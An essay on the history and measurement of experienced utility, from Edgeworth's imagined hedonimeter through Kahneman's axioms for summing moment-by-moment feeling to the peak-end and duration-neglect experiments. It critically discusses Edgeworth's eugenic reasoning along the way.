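# Edgeworth's hedonimeter and Kahneman's revival of experienced utility

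## Edgeworth's imagined pleasure meter and why economists dropped it

The hedonimeter is an imaginary instrument that continuously records how much pleasure a person feels. The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth imagined it in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) as part of an attempt to give ethics and economics a common mathematical basis. Adding up the record would give a person's total happiness over an hour or a lifetime. Economists then still used "utility" much as Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had a century earlier, to mean pleasure and the absence of pain. Over the next fifty years they dropped that meaning and came to use the word for whatever people's choices show they prefer. In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued for reviving the older meaning, along with Edgeworth's method of adding up moments. The dispute matters in practice because someone who wants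 to know whether a treatment or a policy leaves people better off can ask how they felt at the time, how they remember it, or what they would choose, and the answers may disagree.

### The instrument

Edgeworth had argued earlier in the book that mathematical reasoning does not need numbers. One can prove a good deal about maxima knowing only that one quantity exceeds another, or that it grows at a falling rate. But a physicist who writes P and Q for unknown quantities expects somebody to measure them eventually, whereas it seemed doubtful that anyone could even conceive of a precise measurement of pleasure. Edgeworth described the hedonimeter in an appendix to show that such a measurement is conceivable, without proposing to build the device.

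He asks the reader to grant a "psychophysical machine" that registers the height of a person's pleasure from moment to moment, agreeing with the verdict of consciousness or straying from it only by random error. Its index flickers with the passions, steadies during intellectual work, sinks near zero for hours together and occasionally leaps towards infinity. A photographic apparatus traces the height on a vertical plane that moves past at a uniform speed, so that the trace is a graph of pleasure against time. The quantity of happiness between two moments is the area between the trace and the zero line. If p(t) is the height of pleasure at time t, then

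$$H = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} p(t)\,dt$$

A pleasure of height 2 that lasts three hours therefore equals one of height 6 that lasts a single hour.

William Stanley Jevons had already represented total feeling as the area under a curve in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871). He drew a rectangle for the feeling of each minute, then shrank the intervals until the tops of the rectangles became a curve. He treated pain as negative pleasure, so a stretch below the zero line reduces the total. But he had no scale for the vertical axis, since a unit of pleasure seemed to him difficult even to conceive. Others had also imagined measuring devices before Edgeworth. The economist John Weymark has found two, Bentham's "moral thermometer" and the "mental thermometer" of the novelist Maria Edgeworth, Edgeworth's aunt.

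### The unit

Edgeworth turned to psychophysics for his scale. Gustav Fechner and Wilhelm Wundt had developed this experimental study of how sensation grows with stimulus in Germany. His unit is the just perceivable increment, the smallest rise in pleasure a person can notice. A pleasure n increments above zero has height n.

The sum makes sense only if all the steps are the same size. Edgeworth argues by contradiction that they are. If a person preferred one just perceivable increment to another, the only possible reason, within a calculus of pleasure, would be that it was more pleasurable. But then it would consist of at least two perceivable steps, so it would not be a *just* perceivable increment.

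Edgeworth admitted that this argument had "no pretence to deduction". It assumes that any surplus of pleasure will show up as a further countable step, which is close to what he set out to prove. A noticeable step up from boredom might differ in size from one up from delight without anyone being able to tell. Edgeworth called the equality of these steps a first principle incapable of proof. He compared it to the rule in probability theory that cases are equally likely when we see no material difference between them, which people agree to act on but find hard to justify. He also raised an objection from physics, where nobody uses the smallest noticeable warmth as a unit of temperature, because the same rise on a thermometer can feel different at different times. He answered, with some hesitation, that for pleasure the felt quantity is the one that matters.

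Edgeworth also conceded that actual people do not treat all increments as equal, because they give a pleasure less weight merely for lying in the future. He attributed this to imperfect intelligence, which evolution might in the limit correct, and he gave the later parts of the curve full weight.

Edgeworth also had trouble with time. In the body of the book he had called duration "an affair of clockwork", but in the appendix he allowed that thought and feeling can run at different speeds over the same clock time. Dreams, for instance, seem to run fast and at low intensity. A pleasure would then have three dimensions: clock time, subjective time and intensity. In his example, two states last equally long by the clock. The first is about three increments above zero and the second about two, and the first runs at twice the rate of the second. A person could mark intensity and rate separately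 (three and two for the first state, two and one for the second) and multiply them, or could simply mark the states at six and two. If r(t) is the rate, the quantity under the integral becomes r(t)p(t).

Edgeworth thought that people probably combine intensity and rate into a single mark without noticing, and that the result is no vaguer than the marks an examiner gives for excellence. Including the rate makes a bigger difference than he suggested, since it changes the ratio between the two states from 3:2 to 3:1. Anyone who collects ratings of pleasure would also need to know whether people have already allowed for the rate, since multiplying by it again would count it twice.

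### From one person to all sentient beings

Jevons accepted adding up pleasures within one mind but saw no way to compare them between minds. One person might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, he wrote, and if the ratio were the same for every kind of feeling, nobody could ever discover the difference. He thought economists could do without such comparisons, because each person weighs their motives only against each other. Edgeworth also wanted a theory of ethics, which did require them. He remarked that a utilitarian cannot spend sixpence properly without comparing the comfort of different people.

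His argument was that anyone who allows the sum within a single life has already accepted difficulties of the same sort. Subjective time varies within one life as it does between lives. The equality of a person's own increments is an axiom without proof, and it costs no more to widen it: any just perceivable increment, felt by any sentient being at any time, has the same value. The total is then the triple integral that Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus*, had set out in 1879,

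$$\iiint dp\,dt\,dn$$

where dp is a just perceivable increment of pleasure, dt an instant of time and dn a sentient individual. To find the utilitarian's goal one integrates through all time and over all sentience.

One objection is that people feel their own increments but only infer those of others. Edgeworth granted this and replied that many rough measurements can make up for a poor instrument, as they do in astronomy and other sciences that rely on averages. He was right about random error, since the average of n independent readings, each with standard deviation σ, has a standard error of σ/√n, which shrinks as n grows. But Jevons was worried about an error that does not average out. If one group of people feels everything twice as strongly as another and gives no outward sign of it, every reading is wrong in the same direction, and taking more readings does not reduce the error. Edgeworth's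 remaining argument is the appeal to consistency, which he himself described as an argument *ad hominem*. It has force against Jevons, who accepted sums within a life, but not against a sceptic who rejects those sums too.

### Capacity for pleasure

Edgeworth applied the calculus to the distribution of wealth, labour and births. His central concept was capacity for happiness. One person has more of it than another if the first gets more pleasure from the same means and also gains more pleasure from the same addition to those means. Edgeworth also assumed that each further portion of means adds less pleasure than the one before. To produce the most pleasure, small portions of wealth would therefore go first to each of the people with the highest capacity, until another portion would give more pleasure to someone one rank down. People of equal capacity end up with equal shares, and those with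 greater capacity receive more.

Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, traces this reasoning back to Edgeworth's first book, *New and Old Methods of Ethics* (1877). There the total to maximise is

$$\sum_s k_s\,[f(y_s) - f(\beta_s)]$$

in which y is the stimulus that a being s receives, β the threshold below which it feels no pleasure, f a function that rises at a falling rate, and k the being's capacity for pleasure. For a fixed total of stimulus the sum is greatest when k times the slope of f is the same for everyone. If f is a logarithm, as in Fechner's law of sensation, shares are proportional to k, and a person with twice the capacity should receive twice as much.

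The result then depends on who has the larger k, and Edgeworth had no measurements of it. He ranked beings by their place in an "order of evolution", and held that Mr. Pongo, a gorilla famous at the time, should not "count for one". His 1879 essay gave a utilitarian justification, based on what he called "supposed differences of capacity", for the privilege of "civilised above savage", of birth, of talent and of the male sex. He also deduced that groups above a certain capacity should have as many children as possible and groups below it none, though he warned that putting this into practice would require modifications and a high degree of scientific certainty.

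According to Baccini, the scheme made existing hierarchies of race, sex and class look like neutral science. Peter Newman, an earlier commentator, had considered the 1877 book comparatively benign and the eugenics a later addition, but Baccini traces the fault to the variable k, which was there from the start. But he also notes that in 1877 Edgeworth saw no reason to depart from equality among "the modern Aryan races" and reserved privilege for cases where the evolutionary gap was great.

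Edgeworth's case for inequality rests on guesses about how well different people turn wealth into pleasure, not on the hedonimeter itself, which counts an increment of pleasure the same whoever feels it. He wrote that until there was a scientific hedonimetry, the principle that everybody counts for one "should be very cautiously applied". But the lack of measurements is a better argument for equal division. If nobody can tell who is better at turning wealth into pleasure, everyone's expected ability is the same, and dividing wealth equally gives the greatest expected total pleasure.

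### From pleasure to choice

Jevons reviewed the book anonymously in the journal *Mind* (Review of Edgeworth's Mathematical Psychics, 1881). He called it one of the most difficult books he had come across and observed that it leaned towards a hierarchy of ranks. He expected some readers to dismiss it hastily as nonsense and others to see "unquestionable power and originality" in it. Later economists kept Edgeworth's analysis of exchange but dropped the philosophy. Joseph Schumpeter, as Baccini notes, held that one could remove the utilitarianism without loss to the science.

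Jevons had already suggested another way to measure pleasure. He argued that we can judge feelings by the decisions they produce, just as we observe gravity through its effect on a pendulum. "The will is our pendulum", he wrote, and market price lists record its swings. Jevons still treated those swings as evidence about pleasure, but the American economist Irving Fisher wanted to leave pleasure out. In 1892 Fisher protested against the "foisting of Psychology upon Economics" (quoted in Dimand 2023, *Irving Fisher, Ragnar Frisch, and the Elusive Quest for Measurable Utility*).

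Fisher could say this because the theory of demand requires an economist to know only which bundles of goods a person prefers, not how much pleasure each gives. An indifference curve joins the bundles that the person ranks equally, and its slope gives the rate at which they would swap a little of one good for a little of another. Edgeworth had drawn such curves himself, in the same book as the hedonimeter. But his integral requires more than a ranking. If only the order of three outcomes matters, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 describe them no better than 1, 2 and 100, so adding such numbers over time or across people is meaningless.

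Colander (2007), in *Retrospectives*, stresses how much Edgeworth and Fisher shared. Both wanted a workable measure of utility because they thought economic theory ought to guide policy. Edgeworth hoped to get one from physiology, while Fisher hoped to infer one from behaviour. In the 1920s Fisher and the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch each tried to measure how the value of an extra unit of money changes with income, which Fisher hoped would show whether a progressive income tax demands an equal sacrifice from rich and poor. Their method required a class of goods whose marginal utility (the utility of one more unit) does not depend on what else a person consumes, and Dimand reports that they never found one. Economists stopped trying to measure utility in the 1930s and, in Colander's account, ruled happiness outside their subject. They now had a firmer theory of demand, which let them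 predict how people would respond to a tax, but a weaker basis for welfare economics, because they could not say whose loss was greater.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, reduce the usual justification for this change to two claims. The first is that nobody can observe or measure feelings, and the second is that choices already supply all the necessary information, since rational people who want good experiences will choose the options that provide them. The second claim matters more because, if true, it would make a hedonimeter unnecessary even if somebody built one. If it is false, choices cannot substitute for feelings, however hard feelings are to measure.

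Kahneman and colleagues distinguish choice from feeling with an example that the economist Paul Romer suggested. A man with profound amnesia has two toasters in his kitchen. The one on the right works normally, but the one on the left shocks him when he takes out the toast, and he gasps and snatches his hand away. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is equally likely to use either toaster. The toasters have the same decision utility for him, meaning the same weight in his choices, which an observer infers from what he chooses. They differ in experienced utility, which is how good or bad an outcome feels to the person living through it. A complete record of which toaster he used each morning would not show this difference. The evidence for it is his gasp, which is a crude measure of the quantity that Edgeworth's index would have traced.

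## The case for adding up moments

Most of what people want to evaluate lasts longer than an instant and feels better at some times than at others, so Kahneman and colleagues needed a rule for getting from moments to episodes. They start from instant utility, which is how good or bad a single moment feels, as a person reports it or an instrument records it at that moment. Remembered utility is a person's overall rating of an episode after it has ended. A patient can report instant utility during an operation and remembered utility afterwards. Total utility is the value of an episode that someone calculates from its moments by a rule, normally by summing their instant utility over time.

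The episode may have gaps. One of their examples combines a safari in Kenya with the later occasions when the traveller shows slides and tells stories. The pleasure of remembering a holiday therefore counts towards its total utility, at the time of remembering.

Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, point out that a traveller asked how a safari was has to recall the feelings accurately and then combine them sensibly, and people are prone to error at both. The question "Does this hurt?" requires neither. Asking the traveller afterwards is easier than collecting ratings during the trip, but ratings collected at the time don't depend on the traveller's memory and can be combined by arithmetic.

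### Measuring a moment

To the objection that feelings are private and so beyond measurement, Kahneman and colleagues answer that loudness is private too, and psychophysicists measure it. For many sensations the reported intensity R is close to a power of the physical magnitude S,

$$R = kS^a$$

with an exponent a that depends on the kind of sensation. Reports of the pleasure of drinking sugar solutions and of the pain of electric shocks follow equally orderly curves, which look much alike from one person to the next.

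Such curves are good evidence that people's reports vary systematically with what they feel. They do not show whether some people feel everything more strongly than others, as Jevons worried they may. Such a difference would change k but not a, and k also depends on how freely someone uses large numbers. This uncertainty does not affect comparisons between one person's episodes, because multiplying all the values by the same constant never changes which of two episodes has the higher total.

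Kahneman and colleagues also cite agreement between patients and the people watching them. During colonoscopies at a Toronto hospital, an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute while the patients gave no ratings. A score based on those estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own evaluations afterwards, and the physicians' overall ratings correlated at 0.67. Observers can evidently read pain from its outward signs. But the observer's score combined only the worst and final minutes, so the result supports measuring moments more than it supports adding them up.

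A scale of feeling also needs a zero. The authors compare pleasure and pain to heat and cold, which are different qualities that meet at a recognisable point, "neither hot nor cold". If someone puts one hand in warm water and the other in warmer water, both hands eventually feel neutral. The temperature that feels neutral has changed, but the authors think the neutral experience is the same in both hands. They consider it distinctive enough to use in matching feelings across time and, with some caution, across people.

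Misplacing the zero point matters most when episodes differ in length. Suppose a person rates a two-hour episode at 3 and a five-hour episode at 1, for totals of 6 and 5. If the true neutral point is one step lower than the person supposed, the correct ratings are 4 and 2, the totals are 8 and 10, and the longer episode ranks higher.

Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, doubts that the zero point stays fixed. He imagines a woman who grows rich enough for caviar and no longer enjoys tuna as she did. Kahneman and colleagues could reply that her lower rating is correct because the tuna now gives her less pleasure. The rating would be wrong only if she enjoyed the tuna as much as before but now rated the same pleasure lower. *Objective happiness* (Kahneman, 1999) suggests that, in reports of satisfaction, some apparent adaptation to new circumstances is a "satisfaction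 treadmill", in which people raise the standard for declaring themselves satisfied. We cannot tell from the tuna rating alone whether the woman's pleasure or her standard has changed. Mitrouchev accepts that the problem is slight in a short experiment, where people have no time to adapt durably, but it is serious for anyone comparing decades of a life.

### Three axioms and an integral

Edgeworth assumed that the quantity of happiness is the area under the curve. Kahneman and colleagues derive this rule from simpler principles, so anyone who rejects it must also reject at least one of the principles. The principles apply to profiles, which are records of instant utility over an episode, with time measured from the start of the episode.

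Axiom 1 is that joining a neutral period to a profile leaves its total utility unchanged. Axiom 2 is that raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total. Axiom 3, known as separability, is that replacing one part of a profile with one that has higher total utility raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after.

Their Theorem 1 is that the three axioms hold, given a technical condition of continuity, exactly when total utility ranks profiles in the same order as

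$$\int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt$$

Here u(t) is instant utility at time t, T is the length of the episode, and v is a function that converts ratings into amounts that can be added. The function never decreases, gives neutral moments the value 0, and is fixed except for the choice of unit.

The proof divides time into equal intervals. By Axiom 3, replacing one interval with a better one improves the whole experience, regardless of the neighbouring intervals. It then follows from an earlier theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman that each interval has its own score and the total is the sum of these scores. Axiom 1 implies that the same scoring rule applies to every interval. For example, a minute at 5 followed by two neutral minutes must tie with two neutral minutes followed by a minute at 5, because both tie with the minute at 5 on its own. Shrinking the intervals turns the sum into an integral.

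The order of moments therefore makes no difference to the total, which depends only on how long the person spends at each level of feeling. This result depends heavily on Axiom 1, although the axiom looks harmless. If a good ending had value beyond how it felt, a neutral hour after an hour of pain would improve the whole, which the axiom rules out.

The axioms also imply that adding a painful period cannot improve an episode. By Axiom 1, adding a neutral minute doesn't change the episode's total utility. If making that minute painful raised the total, making it neutral again would lower the total, which Axiom 2 rules out. This argument doesn't use Axiom 3, and it requires only a ranking of moments and a neutral point. Someone who accepts the first two axioms but rejects separability, and the integral with it, is therefore still committed to the principle that matters most for the experiments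 on memory.

Axiom 1 also separates a total from an average, because adding a neutral hour to a pleasant day lowers the day's average without changing its total. Kahneman defined a person's "objective happiness" over a period as the average of instant utility. The average and the total rank people identically over periods of equal length, but can rank them differently when the lengths differ. Forty years at 6 have a higher average than eighty years at 5 but a lower total, 240 against 400. The average is easier to estimate, since a researcher can prompt people at random times of day to rate the present moment. Multiplying it by the length of the period gives the total.

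The integral can be derived without treating utility as pleasure and pain. *A Theory of Experienced Utility and Utilitarianism* starts from a person's preferences between experiences, and its axioms yield an integral of the intensity of preference at each instant. More recently, *Classical Utilitarianism Revisited* (2025) takes the integral as the measure of a lifetime's well-being and derives the utilitarian sum across people from further axioms.

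### What the scale must supply

Theorem 1 does not specify the function v, but the choice of v can determine which of two episodes is worse. Suppose a patient rates one pain at 6 for two minutes and another at 3 for four minutes. The table shows the total badness of each under three versions of v, all of which make a rating of 6 worse than a rating of 3.

| True badness of a minute | Two minutes at 6 | Four minutes at 3 |
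|---|---|---|
| The rating itself | 12 | 12 |
| The square of the rating | 72 | 36 |
| The square root of the rating | 4.9 | 6.9 |

If the patient's ratings give only rank order, they do not determine whether the short pain is as bad as the long one, twice as bad, or less bad. Mitrouchev explains that an observer can decide this by judging trade-offs between intensity and duration. If one minute at 6 is as bad as four minutes at 3, a 6 must count four times as much as a 3, which is the ratio of their squares. This judgement goes beyond the ratings and has to come from someone who gives duration its proper weight. A hedonimeter's trace does not contain it unless the marks on the scale are already equal steps.

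Axiom 4 describes a scale with equal steps. Take two profiles and raise instant utility in both by the same amount for the same length of time. Under the axiom, whichever had the higher total still has it. Theorem 2 is that Axioms 1, 2 and 4 hold exactly when total utility ranks profiles by the plain integral of instant utility, with no transformation. To see why, compare a profile with itself, a minute at x followed by a neutral minute. Raise the first minute by e in one copy and the second minute by e in the other. By Axiom 4 the copies still tie, so

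$$v(x+e) = v(x) + v(e)$$

for every x and e, and a function that satisfies this and never decreases is a straight line through zero. Squares fail the test, because going from a pain of 0 to 1 for a minute would add 1 to the badness while going from 6 to 7 would add 13. Edgeworth had assumed equal steps as a first principle. In the version of Kahneman and colleagues, equality is a condition that a set of ratings may or may not meet, and if the ratings fail it one can still rescale them under Theorem 1.

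The scale must also show how much pleasure offsets a given amount of pain. If an episode contains one hour of pleasure and ten hours of discomfort, its total is positive only if the pleasure averages more than ten times the intensity of the discomfort on the transformed scale. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that addicts who do not regret their addiction misjudge this balance because they remember an intense pleasure and a mild distress, ignoring how long each lasted.

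### Order and timing

Kahneman and colleagues apply the separability axiom to feelings rather than to activities, for which it seems plainly false. In their example, whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for a better afternoon depends on whether one spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. They argue that instant utility already includes the effects of earlier and later events. After a morning of tennis the walk feels worse, so the person's ratings during the walk will be lower.

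Mitrouchev is not satisfied, and gives the example of John, who plays football and then has a beer. John rates the game 6 because he is looking forward to the beer, and the beer 7 because he has earned it. If he has the beer first, he rates it only 5, and then rates the game −3 because he is running on a full stomach. The totals are 13 and 2, so the order seems to matter a great deal. Mitrouchev proposes restricting the axiom to episodes far enough apart in time that neither affects the other.

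But the example is consistent with that reply. Swapping the events changed the ratings, and so changed their sum. The example would count against separability only if it showed that feeling 6 and then 7 is better or worse than feeling 7 and then 6. Mitrouchev's example does show that nobody can measure the pleasure of a beer once and use that figure for every beer, so the ratings have to come from the actual sequence.

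The reply also protects the axiom from ordinary counterexamples, because any effect of the order of events counts as a difference in instant utility. To judge the axiom, we have to ask whether order matters when the feelings themselves stay the same. Mitrouchev recounts a thought experiment on this question from Kahneman's *Experienced Utility and Objective Happiness* (2000). A man wins $500, then $10,000, and suddenly dies. He is better off than if he had won the prizes in the reverse order, because a small prize is more enjoyable before a large one. Now suppose we know only that he had two pleasures just before he died, one much greater than the other. Kahneman saw no compelling reason to care which came first. Mitrouchev finds it unclear what the death adds. It presumably rules out later memories that might make one order more pleasant. A reader who still prefers that the man's life end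 on the greater pleasure values the shape of a life apart from how it feels, and no measurement can show that preference to be mistaken.

The integral also gives every moment the same weight, regardless of when it occurs. Economists commonly accept that a rational person may discount future utility. Kahneman and colleagues reply that discounting is natural for someone deciding now, to whom the near future seems more important, but that total utility is not evaluated from any particular date. Without discounting, the long-term harm of a self-destructive habit counts in full against its immediate benefits.

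Against this, Mitrouchev describes a man whose mood is −2 when he gets up for work and 7 when he plays with his cat in the evening. He cares more about the evening and wants it to count for more. But if he cares more because the evening feels better, the 7 already reflects that, and extra weight would count it twice. If he has some other reason, he is asking for something besides pleasure to count. Mitrouchev also considers the philosopher Derek Parfit's defence of neutrality. Parfit imagined someone who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays, and who would choose a very painful operation on a Tuesday over a much milder one on the Wednesday. Parfit allowed that a person may have reasons to accept the greater pain, such as penance or building endurance, but held that the date alone is not a reason. Mitrouchev asks whether a person always needs a reason for such a preference. The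 answer doesn't affect a measurement of how much pain there was, because the operation hurts as much on a Tuesday as on any other day.

Even if it doesn't matter when a moment occurs, we still have to decide whether to measure its length by the clock. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen grants that felt duration seems the more natural measure of how long a pain lasts for the person who has it, but he argues that no known account of felt duration supports this. Clock time therefore remains the workable choice, though Edgeworth's worry about dreams is still unanswered.

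### One number for a whole moment

Kahneman held that the brain continuously evaluates the current state of affairs as good or bad. He called this the Good/Bad dimension, and instant utility is a position on it. It covers more than bodily pleasure, since he thought a purely hedonic concept would be too narrow. Alexandrova (2005), in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'*, reports that he thought of instant utility as the strength of a person's disposition to continue or interrupt what is going on.

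Some moments are hard to place on such a line. Alexandrova mentions running a marathon and reading a tragedy, which can both be good and bad at once. Kahneman conceded that separate systems appear to produce good and bad feeling and that both can be active together, but he maintained that a single value for each moment "remains useful". In the *Preface* to the volume that contains his essay, Kahneman, Diener and Schwarz leave open whether pleasure and pain are opposite ends of one dimension, so that each can cancel the other, or separate attributes of experience.

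Whether good and bad feelings are recorded as one value or two affects the sums. Suppose that a runner's exhilaration at 5 and pain at 5 combine to 0. By Axiom 1, adding an hour of this to the runner's day makes no more difference than adding an hour of feeling nothing. Some people will find that absurd, particularly those who think that pleasure cannot compensate for severe pain. A researcher could avoid the problem by recording the good and the bad separately, but only until a comparison requires a total. Then somebody has to decide how much good offsets how much bad. With Kahneman's single value, the runner, who at least feels both, makes that decision.

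A rating can also leave out part of what a person feels at that moment. If a researcher asks a woman at a concert how much she is enjoying herself, she may rate the music and ignore her worry about a sick child at home. A patient who rates pain during a procedure may leave out fear, or relief that it is nearly over. The theory requires the overall level of feeling, so an accurate rating of only part of it gives the wrong total, though better questions can reduce this error.

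Separating one episode from the rest of a life is harder. A painful course of physiotherapy may have a negative total for the weeks it lasts but lead to years of comfortable walking. An episode's own total shows whether it was worth having only if the rest of life would have been the same without it, which is rarely true of anything important. One can extend the episode to include its aftermath, as Kahneman and colleagues do with the safari slides, but in principle the aftermath continues until death, and nobody has a record that long. The method is therefore most reliable for comparing options with nearly the same consequences, such as two ways of performing the same procedure.

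### The separate value judgement

These arguments concern how to add up experience, and do not settle when the total should decide anything. Kahneman and colleagues say they do not endorse Bentham's view that pleasure and pain are the "sovereign masters" of human action. Their analysis applies only where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion". They say such cases certainly exist but do not include all human outcomes. Kahneman, Diener and Schwarz also write that the quality of life is more than the balance of pleasure and pain.

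They suggest two ways to understand the sum. It may be a standard of correctness for looking back, much as grammar is for speech, or it may be what a benevolent social planner would try to maximise. The comparison with grammar suits the question of how much pleasure or pain an episode contained, which has a right answer that memory can get wrong, but not the question of whether the episode was worth it. Alexandrova gives the example of a mountaineer who looks back on a long and gruelling expedition and decides that it was as good as life gets. Even if the ratings made on the mountain were dismal, the mountaineer could accept them all without changing that judgment.

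Alexandrova also describes a person who is elated at a rival's failure and later ashamed of that elation. Kahneman could count the shame as another unpleasant moment that lowers the total. She thinks this misses the point, because the person now denies that the elation was happiness at all, and no rating made at the time could have included that judgement. She grants that the elation was pleasant. She therefore objects to treating total utility as a complete measure of a person's well-being. That requires a judgement about what matters in a life, which Kahneman and colleagues left to others. Kahneman later came to doubt that most people would decide in favour of experience.

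## Whether memory misjudges experience: the peak-end studies

If people's overall ratings of past episodes matched total utility, a single question afterwards could replace moment-by-moment ratings. In the early 1990s Kahneman and several co-workers began comparing overall ratings with total utility, and reported two regularities. One, the peak-end rule, is that remembered utility is close to the average of the utility at the most intense moment and at the last one. The other, duration neglect, is that an episode's length has little effect on how people remember it.

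### Films and colonoscopies

Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people sixteen short films without plots. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes, with much the same content. Viewers moved a knob throughout to show how good or bad they felt, and after each film they rated their overall pleasure or discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues report that the average of the peak and final readings correlated at 0.77 with the later ratings of pleasant films and at 0.69 with those of unpleasant films. With that average held constant, the correlations between a film's length and its rating were 0.06 and −0.02.

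Viewers might have taken a question about overall discomfort to be about the worst moment. So in a second study the researchers asked for rankings of unpleasant clips to help compile a videotape that would cause future audiences as little unpleasantness as possible overall. The clips' length had no effect on these rankings either.

Patients at the Toronto hospital followed the same pattern when they rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. Their overall ratings afterwards correlated at 0.67 with the peak-end average but at only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, although length varied widely (the mean was 23 minutes and the standard deviation 13). One patient had an 8-minute procedure that ended in severe pain, and another had a 24-minute procedure that ended more gently. The first patient remembered the procedure as worse than the second did, although most people who look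 at the two records think the second patient had the worse time.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial of 682 patients that tested whether a gentler ending causes a better memory, which such comparisons between patients do not show. Staff opened a sealed envelope during the final stage of each procedure to learn the patient's group. For half the patients, the physician then left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but usually hurt less than what had come before. The patients did not know about the change. Those given the longer ending had an average pain of 1.7 out of 10 in the last three minutes, against 2.5 in the other group, and rated the whole procedure at 4.4 rather than 4.9. They were also less likely to rank it as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences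 (8.3% against 14.0%).

The effect on behaviour is less certain. Over about the next five years, 53% of patients who had the extended procedure returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and abnormal findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher with the extension, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 96% higher.

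The trial also doesn't show that the extended group suffered more in total. Multiplying average pain by average length gives about 97 for that group and 99 for the other, because chance differences between patients outweighed one extra minute of mild pain. To find out whether people will choose more pain over less, researchers had to put the same person through both.

### The cold-water experiment

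In an earlier study, people judged a stranger's discomfort from ratings made every five minutes. They thought the series 2, 5, 8, 4 was much less bad than 2, 5, 8, although the first was the second with five more minutes of discomfort added. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people would choose the same way for themselves.

Thirty-two male students were told to expect three trials with a hand in cold water. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenter raised the temperature to about 15°C without telling him. Most students found the warmer water still painful, but less so. Half the students had the long trial first. Throughout both trials, students turned a dial to rate their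 discomfort from 0 to 14. They then chose which of the two to repeat as the third trial, which never took place.

Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the long trial. Among the 21 whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points during the extra half-minute, 17 chose it, as did 5 of the other 11. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 37 new participants and no dial, in case rating the pain had drawn attention to its worst and final moments. Twenty-four of them (65%) chose the long trial.

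The 21 students whose pain clearly fell had a mean discomfort of 8.5 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90 seconds. If we assume for simplicity that their discomfort was 8.5 for the whole first minute and then fell steadily, the discomfort in the short trial adds up to 60 × 8.5 = 510. The long trial includes the same 510 plus 30 seconds at an average of 6.45, for a total of about 704.

| Rule | Short trial | Long trial | Less bad |
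|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over every second | 510 | 704 | Short |
| Average of peak and end | 8.5 | 6.45 | Long |
| Average over every second | 8.5 | 7.8 | Long |

The short trial has the lower sum even without the simplification, because the first minute was nearly identical in both trials and the extra pain in the long trial could only add to its sum. But the last row of the table shows that the experiment can't distinguish the peak-end rule from a plain average. Most of these students chose as if they were averaging their discomfort in some way rather than adding it up. The choices of the other 11 students, whose pain hardly changed, also fit averaging better. For them the long trial was about one and a half times as bad by the sum but about equally bad by either average, and they split almost evenly between the two trials, though 11 people are too few to prove much.

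After choosing, most students said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. The students' choices correlated at 0.80 with their comparisons of discomfort but only at 0.16 with their comparisons of length. Kahneman and colleagues infer that people usually knew which trial was longer and did not use the information. That is probably true of many of them, but only 17 of the 32 students correctly identified the longer trial. Nine noticed no difference and six thought the long trial was the shorter one, so some of the neglect of the trials' length may be ordinary forgetting.

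Charles Schreiber and Kahneman found the same preference with loud sounds. People heard ten seconds of an unpleasant noise at 78 decibels, and also the same noise followed by four more seconds at 66 decibels. More of them chose to hear the longer version again, and this preference did not change with practice over a series of ten decisions.

### Later tests

In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis of 174 results, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) found that the peak-end measure correlated at 0.58 with people's later evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66) and that duration had essentially no effect. But the average of the whole experience predicted the evaluations about as well. There was an earlier hint of this in the colonoscopy trial by Redelmeier and colleagues, where patients' overall ratings correlated at 0.56 with their average pain, 0.44 with their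 peak pain and 0.33 with their final pain, though the researchers did not report a figure for the peak and end combined.

These measures are hard to separate, because an episode with a terrible peak and a bad ending usually has a bad average too. *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of a demanding mental task, found that the average, peak and end each helped predict how people remembered the task, but the total did not. Accordingly, in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe duration neglect as averaging the elements of an experience instead of summing them.

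On this reading, people remember roughly how bad an episode was per minute but fail to multiply by the number of minutes. That is a smaller fault than forgetting everything except two moments, and a researcher can partly correct it. In 1997 Kahneman and colleagues suggested asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, then combining the answers.

The ending may also matter less than the founding experiments suggested. *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation* reports a randomised trial in which some participants did two extra minutes of easier exercise at the end of a strenuous test. Among these 47 people, peak breathlessness accounted for 43% of the variation in the breathlessness they recalled, and adding the final rating did not improve the prediction.

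Studies of pleasant experiences have given mixed results. A 2008 study found that children were less satisfied with a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum than with the chocolate bar alone. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (Mah and Bernstein, 2019) reports three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97 that did not find the effect. In the first experiment, people rated a Mars bar at 5.72 on a seven-point scale and a Mars bar followed by a lollipop at 5.76. The data favoured the absence of a peak-end effect over its presence by 12 to 1.

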